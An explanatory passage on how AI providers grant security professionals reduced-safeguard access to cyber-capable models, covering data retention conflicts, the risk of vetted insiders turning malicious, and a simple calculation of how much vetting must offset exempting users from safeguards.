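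A company that investigates break-ins may promise its clients that no outsider will keep their data. That promise conflicts with how providers detect misuse, because a pattern of harmful requests may show up only in stored records.

Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, once excluded organisations whose data Anthropic had agreed not to retain. The current programme generally requires members to let Anthropic retain data, but an organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can now use the programme without data retention for internal security work. This probably won't help the investigators, because work for clients counts as external use and needs separate approval.

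Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a newer option that may suit them better, a system that keeps the data for detecting misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls. Storing the data there should make it easier for the firm to keep its promise, but the system also has to stop a dishonest customer from deleting the evidence. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention with Daybreak membership, and customers who do have zero data retention must set up a separate system, Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber.

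### The vetted insider who turns malicious

Suppose a penetration tester passes every check, works honestly for two years, and then starts selling access to clients' networks. The checks couldn't have revealed an intention the tester didn't yet have. The tester's harmful requests also look much like their normal work.

An exemption makes each such person more dangerous, so verification has to make them much rarer. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 unverified users are malicious, and the standard safeguards stop 95% of them. Five succeed. If verified users faced no safeguards at all, five malicious people among 100,000 would be enough to produce the same number of successes. Verification would have to make malicious users 20 times rarer just to keep the risk unchanged. In general, if the standard safeguards stop a share b of malicious users, the factor is

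1 ÷ (1 − b).

If standard safeguards stop 99% of misuse attempts, exempting verified users from all of them adds no risk only if vetting makes attempts 100 times rarer among those users. The better the standard safeguards are, the more careful the vetting has to be. Real exemptions leave some safeguards in place, which lowers the factor. They can also be worthwhile even if they add some risk, because they let the honest majority do work that protects other people.

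Both companies try to limit what an insider can do. Anthropic caps the number of users in its higher tiers, requires background checks for them and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In-house teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Verifying users' identities may also deter misuse, since investigators would know whom to look for. The physical keys that OpenAI requires are meant to stop outsiders from stealing an honest member's account.

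None of these measures confines the tester to approved targets. OpenAI says that expanding access responsibly will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission. A provider could, for instance, loosen restrictions only for systems whose owners have confirmed the test. The tester could still betray a client who had agreed to a test, but would have only the same restricted model as other users for attacking anyone else.
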